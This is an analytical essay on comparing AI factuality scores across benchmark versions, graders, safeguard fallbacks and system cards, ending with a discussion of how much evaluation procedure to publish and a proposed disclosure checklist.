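In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions and the "saturated" ones, which models had become too good at to be informative. It also added new questions and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In its October announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6.

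A mean so far above the median suggests that most models' scores barely changed while a minority fell much further. The models with the larger drops were probably strong ones, because a weak model had fewer correct answers to lose on the removed questions. Converting old scores by subtracting 2 from each would therefore give the wrong result for most models.

Even so, the top scores show real progress. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with a net score of 4.8 and that only three models scored above zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 came out, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The new questions lowered most models' scores, so the rise looks smaller than it was. Greater caution can't explain the rise either, because a net score can never exceed accuracy. A model needs at least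 67% correct answers to score 67, and Fable 5.2 has 79%.

The last step in that sequence is the easiest to interpret, because the scores of 48 and 67 come from the same version and grader. With 3,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of at most about 3 points. Artificial Analysis had also tested Fable 5.1 by October, when the leader scored 48, so Fable 5.1 scored at most 48. Fable 5.2 therefore improved on its predecessor by at least 19 points.

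Scores are also comparable only if the models do the same amount of reasoning. Fable 5.2 scores 67 at its highest effort setting, 65 at the second highest and 64 at the third. An evaluator who tested a new model at the highest setting and an old one two settings lower could find a 3-point gap between models that know the same amount.

### Separate weights for knowledge and caution

The Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 5%, instead of using the net score. It began weighting the two separately in June 2026, at 8% and 4%.

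The two measures have very different leaders. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Fable 5.2's published scores imply that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21). LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, despite having only 1.7 billion parameters, which suggests that the rate indicates little about how much a model knows.

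Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family, showed a similar split. It ranked first on net score and accuracy but 15th on non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Publishing both components makes it easier to see whether a new model knows more or guesses more. Adding them together partly obscures this again. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 5, all of it for never hallucinating, while a model that answered every question and got 49% right would score 4.9. The Index's weights also change over time, so a model's Index score can change even if its answers stay the same.

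### One name, different measurements

Two scores published for the same benchmark may use different metrics. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected edition of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F-score of 55.6 and an accuracy of 54.5%. The numbers are close only because the model attempts about 96% of the questions. A successor that also answered 54.5% of the questions correctly but abstained on 30% would have an F-score of 64.1. Comparing that F-score with the older model's accuracy would suggest a gain of almost 10 points, even though both models answered the same share of questions correctly.

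AA-Omniscience has a more striking discrepancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet it scored no more than 48 in Artificial Analysis's October results, at least 9 points lower.

Several differences could have contributed. Anthropic used only the public questions, and its September card predates version 1.1. Artificial Analysis used the new set, which no longer contained those questions. Anthropic does not name its grader in the section on factual hallucinations, so the two organizations may have graded answers differently. Sampling error also matters, because a net score of 57 on 600 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

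Both scores may be accurate for what they measure, but mixing them is misleading. A reader who compared Anthropic's 57 for Mythos 5.1 with the 48 that Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 might conclude that Opus 5.5 was less factual. In the one test that covered both underlying models, Opus 5.5 did at least as well.

### When another model gives the answer

Safeguards can also mean that the model named on a leaderboard did not answer every question. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default, but developers can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

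Evaluators differed in how they handled refusals and fallbacks, where another model answers instead of Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a choice between a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable 5 alone, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the answer did not show which model had written it, so evaluators had to search separate logs to find out.

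Suppose the classifiers stop 5% of the questions on a factuality test. Fable has a net score of 50 on the others, and the fallback model would score 44 on the ones that were stopped. An evaluator could report any of these results:

| Treatment of the stopped questions | Net score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 |
| Let the fallback model answer | 49.7 |
| Count refusals as abstentions | 47.5 |
| Count refusals as incorrect | 42.5 |

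A model's score could therefore rise by 7 points only because the evaluator turned on the fallback instead of counting refusals as wrong answers.

The safeguards also change between releases. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. It also used the newer Claude Opus 5 as the fallback for biology when it tested Fable 5.1's behavior with safeguards on. Either change could raise Fable's factuality score even if the main model had not improved.

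Such changes are unlikely to explain much of Fable 5.2's 19-point lead over Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 could also have scored 67 without safeguards, and the evaluator counted refusals as abstentions, the classifiers would have had to block about 28% of the questions to lower its score to 48.

Artificial Analysis labels its entry for the new model "Default Fallback", so readers can see that the score is for the whole system, including the fallback model. That is the right measure for a customer who will use the system in that form, but someone studying the underlying model's knowledge needs a score for only the questions that model answered itself. An evaluator could serve both by publishing both scores and the share of questions that went to the fallback model.

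### The changing tests in Anthropic's system cards

The tests also change across a developer's own reports, even though one company runs them all. The table shows which kinds of factuality test have their own section in four of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, starting with the card for Claude Mythos Preview. A false-premise test checks whether a model notices that a question assumes something untrue.

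| System card | Factual questions | Factual questions in several languages | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes | No | No |

The choice of factual questions has also narrowed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists three benchmarks: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. The corresponding sections for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cover only the public questions from AA-Omniscience.

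Readers cannot compare Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on 100Q-Hard, because its card gives no result for that benchmark in the section on factual hallucinations. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure about 12.9% of the questions and answered about 27% incorrectly.

Anthropic has added other honesty tests. One, used for Opus 5, checks whether the model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool or guesses how it works. Such tests may be closer to how people now use these models, but their scores cannot continue a trend measured with the earlier tests.

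Anthropic does not name a grader in the factual hallucination sections of the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards. Both sections compare the new model with older Claude models, but Anthropic does not say whether it reran the older models or reused earlier results. The comparisons within each card are sound if it ran or regraded all the models together, but if it reused old scores, a change of grader could account for part of the difference.

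Readers can partly check whether the evaluation procedure changed between two cards when the same model appears in both. Mythos 5, for example, is a comparison model in both the Opus 5 card and the Mythos 5.1 card. If its score on the same questions differed by more than random variation would explain, the procedure must have changed. A matching score would suggest that the procedure stayed the same, though two changes could have canceled each other out.

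### More right answers and more wrong ones

Even when the procedure stays the same, a newer model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more correct answers and 6 more incorrect ones per 100 questions. Its net score rose by about 5 points, to 49.

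Whether that counts as progress depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Opus 5 scores 5 points higher if the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, but 7 points lower if the penalty is three times the reward (11 − 18 = −7). The two models tie when the penalty is about 1.8 times the reward.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, although the difference was within the error bars, so it must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. On accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would look like a clear improvement. It probably did provide more knowledge, but it also made about as many additional errors as one would expect from a model that had become more willing to answer when its chances of being right were roughly even.

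A comparison between generations needs at least the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions for both models. If the new model has a larger share of correct answers and no larger share of incorrect ones, it is better under any reasonable penalty for incorrect answers. If both shares rise, the evaluator has to say what penalty the claim of progress assumes.

### Putting old and new models on the same scale

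When a benchmark changes, the most direct way to compare old and new models is to run the old models on the new version. Suppose an old model scored 40 on the first version of a test and a new model scores 45 on the second. If the old model scores 33 on the second version, the gain on that version is 12 points. Comparing the published scores would give a gain of only 5, because the second version is 7 points harder for the old model.

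The 12 points are in the units of the new version, which may not be the same size as the old ones. Suppose the scores are net scores, and the evaluator made the second version by removing 10% of the questions, all of which both models answer correctly. The conversion is then:

new score = (old score − 10) / 0.9

This turns the old model's 40 into about 33. Converting in the other direction turns the new model's 45 into 50.5, so the gain on the first version would have been 10.5 points. Removing easy questions widened the gap to about 12 points, even though the models and their answers are the same.

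The choice of questions to remove can also affect the gap between the old and new models' scores, just as a difficulty filter puts the models used to build it at a disadvantage. Removing questions that the old model got right discards some of its lucky guesses, while the new model's lucky guesses still count.

If only the answer key or the grader has changed, the evaluator can regrade the old model's saved answers instead of running the model again. Artificial Analysis did this in November 2026, when it regraded all models on a physics test after the test's makers improved the grading.

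Even a small correction to a test can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares how well companies that host the same open-weight models preserve those models' accuracy. One of its three tests has 25 questions about long documents. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for two of these questions and updated the grader. It warned that raw scores on that test were not directly comparable with earlier ones. The new keys alone could move a score by up to 8 points, since two questions are 8% of the test.

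The company scored 48 hosted models and reference copies under both versions. The Index also has some protection against such changes, because it expresses each result as a percentage of what a reference copy of the same model scores on the same test. A faulty answer key that lowers both scores by a point has little effect on the ratio. The combined index still changed by an average of 1.6 points across the 45 hosted models with scores under both versions, although some of that was probably random variation.

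Two versions of a benchmark often share many questions. An evaluator who has saved the results for each question can compare an old model and a new one on those questions alone. If 2,000 questions appear in both versions, and the old model answered 900 of them correctly and the new one 1,140, accuracy on the shared questions rose from 45% to 57%. The grader and the reference answers have to be the same for both models, so the evaluator may need to regrade the old model's answers first.

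The shared questions may not represent the whole test, however. They exclude the questions the makers removed or added, and the added ones may cover subjects in which the models differ more. The shared set also shrinks over several revisions, which increases sampling error.

**Linking versions statistically.** An evaluator can also estimate how the two scales relate by using a group of models scored on both versions. Suppose three models scored 10, 25 and 40 on the old version and 0, 17 and 33 on the new one. These pairs fit the conversion formula above almost exactly. A fourth model scored 28 on the old version but is no longer available. By the formula, its estimated score on the new version is 20, about 25 points below the new model's 45.

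Real models will not fit a line so neatly. The uneven drops from AA-Omniscience version 1 to version 1.1 suggest that a linked score could be several points off for an individual model. The evaluator can measure this error by leaving out one of the models with both scores, predicting its new score from the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual score.

A more elaborate method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, all on one scale. In the simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is:

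P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Models do not all have to answer the same questions, as long as enough questions or models overlap between versions to put the scores on a common scale.

This simple form assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. That is doubtful for factual questions, because one model may do well on law and poorly on biology, and another the reverse. The method also doesn't naturally account for abstentions. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same net score but answer different shares of the questions, and a single ability value would hide that difference. An evaluator could link accuracy and the share of incorrect answers separately, then calculate the net score from both.

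For tests in which graders choose between two models' work, Artificial Analysis uses the simpler method of fixing one model's rating and measuring the others relative to it. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash always has a rating of 1,600 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The company reports that adding this anchor shifted the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models. In October 2026 it also launched a Progress Index, which tracks models' general capability over time on one continuous scale. A similar index for factuality alone would make it much easier to check claims about how factuality changes between model generations.

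### Models that are no longer available

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it or give it new questions, but evaluators that saved its answers can still regrade them.

Once Google withdraws a grader such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, nobody can use it to grade a new model's answers, so the old series of scores cannot continue unchanged. The evaluator has to regrade the old answers with the new grader or, if it did not save them, use other models to estimate how the change of grader affects scores. The best time to measure that effect is while the old grader is still available.

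Open-weight models make good long-term reference points because anyone can keep a copy. Artificial Analysis chose an open-weight Qwen model to simulate the customer in one of its older tests, partly so that the same version would remain available.

The same model weights can score differently on different hosts. In the Endpoint Accuracy Index, 24 of the 103 hosted models scored statistically below their reference copies. On a set of difficult science questions, the reference copy of GLM-5.3 scored 63.6%. A host that limited output to 16,384 tokens got 7.6%, because the limit cut off long reasoning before the model could answer. An evaluator who reran an old model through such a host could attribute the low score to a harder benchmark and overstate the new model's gain.

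### Leaked questions

A model can also score higher because its training data included the questions or pages discussing them. This particularly affects trends, because newer models' training data is more likely to include a published benchmark. Artificial Analysis released the 600 public AA-Omniscience questions in November 2025. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026 and Mythos 5.1's to June 2026, so both could have been trained on the questions, whereas models that finished training before November 2025 could not have been.

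The net scores of 49 and 57 in Anthropic's system cards come entirely from questions that were public before the models' training data ended. This does not show that either model learned the answers, because developers can filter known test questions out of their training data. Anthropic says it cleans and filters its data in several ways, but does not mention AA-Omniscience. The Artificial Analysis scores on version 1.1 are better evidence of progress in this respect, because the company removed the public questions.

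Artificial Analysis also published a new public subset with version 1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. This close match shows that the subset represents the full test well, but it does not rule out leakage. The scores date from the launch, when the new public questions had only just appeared, and Artificial Analysis had adjusted the subset so that models would perform about equally on both parts. The match also does not show whether models had learned the earlier 600 questions.

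Older models score almost the same on the public and private questions, which gives evaluators a baseline. If a model released in 2027 scores 8 points higher on the public questions while the older models still show almost no difference, leakage would be a likely explanation. Evaluators should look at each model separately, because one model with an 8-point difference would barely change a correlation across 86 models and would raise the average difference by less than 0.1 points.

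Small advantages will be hard to detect. If the public subset has 600 questions, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 6 points for a single model. A developer's successive models could therefore each gain 2 or 3 points from leaked questions, and the gain would be hard to detect in any one of them. Pooling several new models would give a more precise estimate, and so would replacing the public questions regularly and checking whether the newest models' advantage disappears. But each replacement creates another version that evaluators have to link to the previous one.

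## Should evaluation procedures be published?

When Artificial Analysis published 600 of its AA-Omniscience questions, it let anyone check them but also made it possible for later models to learn them in training. Every benchmark maker faces this trade-off with its questions. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can still publish most of the rest of its procedure, including the grading prompt and the scoring formula.

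### What outsiders can do with each part

| Part of the procedure | What an outsider can check with it | What its release puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whether they are clear and relevant | Models may learn them in training |
| Answer key | Whether the reference answers are true | Models may learn the answers or find them by searching |
| Grader model and version | Whether two scores come from the same grader | Developers may train models to please that grader |
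| Grading prompt | How the grader treats hedges, partial answers and extra detail | Developers may tune their models' phrasing to it |
| Instructions to the tested model | Whether they encourage guessing or abstaining | Very little |
| Sampling settings | Whether an output limit or randomness affected the score | Very little |
| Formula | What a wrong answer costs | Developers may tune how often a model abstains |
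| Individual answers with labels | Where the grader made mistakes | The answers reveal most of the questions |
| Change history | Whether old and new scores are comparable | Very little |

The individual answers are the most useful to outsiders, who can regrade them with another grader even after a company has withdrawn the model. They also reveal the most about the test. An evaluator with secret questions could number them and publish only the labels, such as "question 1,412: incorrect". Outsiders could then recalculate the score under any formula and compare two models question by question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but they could not find the grader's mistakes without seeing the answers.

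Publishing a grading prompt carries a small risk. Under SimpleQA's prompt, a reply that gives only "October 2018" for the *Cry Pretty* date may avoid being graded "incorrect" if it adds "but I don't know the day". A developer that has read the prompt could train its model to add such phrases. Each time this worked, the net score would rise by one question's worth, although the model's answers would be no more accurate. But if the prompt isn't published, outside readers cannot tell what "incorrect" means in the score.

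### The case for openness

Full Fact wants public trust in chatbots to rest on "evidence rather than marketing claims". Supporters of openness usually want others to be able to repeat a result, find errors in it, and see whether the evaluator made choices that favored one model.

The developers of Inspect Evals tried to replicate one of Google's results on SimpleQA Verified, using the small model GPT-5 nano. They got an accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 10.2% in Google's paper, and the model attempted 42.2% of the questions in both cases. But the paper does not specify how long the model's output could be, so the developers used the highest limit OpenAI allows. Accuracy fell with a much lower limit, so this one missing setting might have made the replication seem to fail if they had chosen differently. Amatya and colleagues had more trouble replicating training methods, because some of the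 original code was never released.

Favorable choices of set-up are harder to detect. Epoch AI disclosed how many wordings it had tried before it settled on its "guessing game" instruction. A less careful developer could try ten set-ups and report only the one that gives its own model the highest score. If the ten are equally defensible and the model's scores vary randomly across them with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the average. Outsiders could not detect this from the published set-up alone. They would need to know how many set-ups the developer tried, or have enough of the procedure to run the alternatives.

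### The "dishonesty rate" chart

An error in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how published detail lets readers catch mistakes. Anthropic captioned one chart "Dishonesty rate". The chart covers questions with false premises, such as questions about nonexistent research. Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%, so the caption, taken literally, means that Anthropic's most capable model at the time was also its most dishonest.

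A reader pointed this out in a forum post and suspected a labeling mistake, because the chart's title and context suggested the opposite. The reader had also uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the charts had any problems, and it flagged this one first.

The reader was almost certainly right. Next to the chart, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was the most likely to push back on false premises. The online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* also treats the 80.0% as an honesty rate.

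The reader found a similar problem in a chart about input hallucinations, in which a model responds as if it had a tool or document that nobody gave it. The chart is captioned "Hallucination rate" and shows Mythos Preview at 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context, yet Anthropic's text lists Mythos Preview's rate as the lowest in both settings. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.6's rate as elevated, because it selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, but that model's bar for missing tools is only 26.0%. The bars would match the text if they showed the share of responses without a hallucination, in which case Opus 4.6 hallucinated in 74% of the missing-tool responses.

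Such labels can mislead people who later quote the numbers. For example, a news article about Claude Opus 4.7 described similar figures of around 90% as hallucination rates, although in context they were the share of responses without a hallucination.

Anthropic published a revised version of the card on April 8, 2026, one day after the original. Its changelog lists four changes, including corrected typos in two model names and the removal of a misattributed quote, but both captions are still there. According to jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, Anthropic made further corrections on April 14. The summary does not describe them, so it is unclear whether they included the captions. It is also unclear whether Anthropic replied to the reader.

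Anthropic has corrected charts openly in other cases. The changelog for Claude Opus 4.5's card records a fix to a single figure number in a caption. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and a minor error in its description of another chart's results. A changelog like this takes little effort to keep and helps readers know which copy of a chart to trust.

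Readers could catch the caption errors because the text contradicted them. If a grader had marked hundreds of true answers as false, the chart and the text would have matched, and both would have been wrong. Only someone with access to the individual answers could have found that error. The reader who questioned the captions thanked Anthropic for the detail it publishes and hoped it would not respond by publishing less.

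### The case for withholding

Anyone can download the questions and answers in SimpleQA Verified, so they can easily end up in a model's training data. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Memorized answers raise a model's score without making the model more reliable on other questions.

Publishing a benchmark also causes problems for developers that try to avoid training on it. According to jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, Anthropic left one public benchmark out of the Mythos Preview card because it could not cleanly remove the effect of training data. When a test allows web search, the model can also look up a published answer key. Anthropic includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, presumably to keep models away from pages that discuss the questions.

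A developer can also tune a model to a public test without training on its questions, by running the test on every trial version of the model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some of those gains will be due to luck, for the same reason that the best of ten set-ups looks better than it is. Publishing the procedure makes this kind of tuning easier, though it also makes it easier to catch an evaluator that selects among set-ups.

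Artificial Analysis has moved toward secrecy for these reasons. In October 2026, it announced that tests with private questions or withheld answers now made up 60% of its Intelligence Index, the first time they had been a majority. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists five of the nine tests as private, including AA-Omniscience, and the weights of those five add up to 60%. For one of them, the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, the company says the tasks stay private to avoid contamination.

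Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a private answer key for mistakes, so they depend on the owner, who may miss most of them for a long time, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

Testing most leading models also exposes private questions to the models' developers, because these models run only on the developers' servers. The developers do not receive the answer key, but their staff or another model could look up most answers to factual questions. An evaluator can ask a developer to promise not to store or train on the questions, but usually cannot check that the promise is kept. Keeping questions private protects best against web crawlers and against developers whose models have not yet taken the test.

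### Arrangements in between

Artificial Analysis uses private questions but publishes most of its procedure. It gives the number of questions, number of runs, scoring method and weight for every test in its index. AA-Omniscience v1.1, for example, has 3,000 questions, each asked once without tools. It also publishes a version history and the grading prompts for several tests. Readers can therefore judge whether the formula is sensible and whether a jump in scores coincided with a change of grader, but they cannot tell whether a particular reference answer is right.

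A small public sample partly fills that gap. Suppose outsiders looked up the answers to 600 public questions and found 18 faulty ones. They could estimate that 3% of the private key is also faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. The estimate is valid only if faults are as common in the public sample as in the private set. Artificial Analysis matched its new public subset to the private set on accuracy and hallucination rate, but this does not guarantee an equal share of faults. An evaluator might well check the questions it is about to publish more carefully than the others.

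A sample would also show what kinds of mistakes to look for. According to the benchmark's web page, Jackson and colleagues had a language model write the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. If the model regularly misread tables, for instance, a few hundred examples would probably be enough to reveal the pattern.

A private portion of a benchmark helps only if someone uses it. MASK, which tests whether models will state things they believe to be false when pressured, has a public set and a private one. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview only on the public set, and disclosed this in the card.

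Some benchmark makers withhold only the answers. CritPt, a physics test, grades models' answers on an official server. Withholding the answers protects problems that take an expert days to solve, but it would do little for SimpleQA, because annotators found every answer on the web.

Epoch AI lets people read its evaluation logs in a viewer but blocks bots, which makes it harder for crawlers to copy the logs. A reader can open a run, such as GPT-5's on SimpleQA Verified, and see each question with the model's answer and grading details, so anyone who doubts a score can look for wrong labels. Blocking bots matters less for SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are already public, than it would for a private benchmark. Someone could still copy a private benchmark's questions from the viewer by hand and post them elsewhere.

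Inspect Evals, the British government's evaluation collection, takes the most open approach. Its code is public, and anyone can switch the grader with one command-line option, for example from GPT-4o to a Claude model, and see how much the scores change.

However, open code does not guarantee that two people will get the same score. The default grader for SimpleQA Verified is "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", a dated version that should stay the same. The default for the original SimpleQA is "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI can attach to an updated model, so two people who run the same code a year apart may have different graders. The output limit can also affect the score. It defaults to 2,048 tokens, but the developers used 128,000 to match Google's result, so anyone who runs GPT-5 nano with the defaults should expect less than the documented score.

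Evaluators could also give auditors access that the public does not have. Full Fact describes its planned benchmark as publicly available and auditable, but the plan, which predates its first report, does not specify who could audit the benchmark or what they would see. Confidential access would have a clear advantage for a set of 22 questions, because a company that knew the questions could correct its chatbot's answers to those 22 and change nothing else. An auditor could check the marking of a random sample of replies and report the error rate without revealing the questions. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

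### Anthropic's internal test

Anthropic publishes little about 100Q-Hard, describing it only as an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The models answered without web search or other tools, and a grader labeled each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. Anthropic does not name the grader or publish example questions or a list of topics.

Even the number of questions is uncertain. The name suggests 100, but a single run of 100 questions would produce a whole percentage, and Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly. Either there are more questions or the figure is an average over several runs. With 100 questions, the margin of sampling error would be about 10 points either way. Mythos Preview's 19-point lead over Opus 4.6 would probably be real, but a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

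The secrecy keeps the questions from web crawlers and competitors, but Anthropic's staff could still run the test on every trial version of a model and choose the one that scores best. Nothing suggests that they do, though outsiders cannot rule it out. Outsiders have less reason to worry about Artificial Analysis, which does not build the leading models it ranks. A developer can also stop reporting an internal test whenever it likes, and nobody else can continue the series of results.

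Anthropic could make the results more credible without releasing the current questions. It could publish their number and topics, the grading prompt and a few retired examples. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When Anthropic retired the test and released the questions, outsiders could recalculate the code and confirm that the questions had stayed the same.

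### What the law requires

Developers of the most capable models now have legal duties to disclose evaluations, mainly those concerning severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risks under the act include expert-level help with making biological weapons.

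Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models report to the AI Office on how they evaluated "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce these risks.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish an ordinary factuality score or explain its grading. The rules could cover a factuality test if a developer used it to assess one of the severe risks, for example by checking whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen are accurate. Safety would then be a good reason to keep the questions secret.

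Anthropic's reports reflect this division. Its compliance framework for systemic risk covers both the California act and the EU code. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discusses this framework together with its tests for biological and chemical risks and for risks from autonomous models, and reports the results on factual questions in a separate chapter on alignment. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves what to disclose about the grading of those questions.

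### A minimum disclosure list

A short list of fields would cover most of what a reader needs to interpret a factuality score. The table fills in these fields for Mythos Preview's result on SimpleQA Verified. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. "Blank" means that Anthropic does not give the information in the section of the card that reports the result.

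| Field | Mythos Preview on SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | SimpleQA Verified, from Google |
| Questions and answer key | Public |
| Tested model and tools | Final version of the model, no web search or other tools |
| Reasoning effort, temperature and output limit | Blank |
| Instructions to the model | Blank |
| Number of runs | Blank |
| Grader model and exact version | Blank |
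| Grading prompt | Blank, except for the names of the three labels |
| Human check of the grader | Blank |
| Formula | Correct answers minus incorrect ones |
| Individual answers with labels | Blank |
| Change history | Dated changelog for the whole card |

For models such as Fable 5, whose safeguards can block a question or pass it to an older model, evaluators should also report how many questions were affected and how they counted them.

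Seven of the twelve fields are blank, even though the benchmark is entirely public. Of these, the instructions matter most, since Epoch AI nearly eliminated abstentions on the same benchmark by changing their wording. Anthropic could fill six of the blanks with a paragraph and an appendix. The seventh, the individual answers, would take more space, but publishing them would not reveal any secret questions.

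Epoch AI already publishes its instructions, its code and the individual answers for this benchmark. It does not name the grader model on its page, but readers can consult the code. For a private benchmark such as AA-Omniscience, an evaluator could fill in every field except the questions, the answer key and the full answers, and publish numbered labels in place of the full answers.
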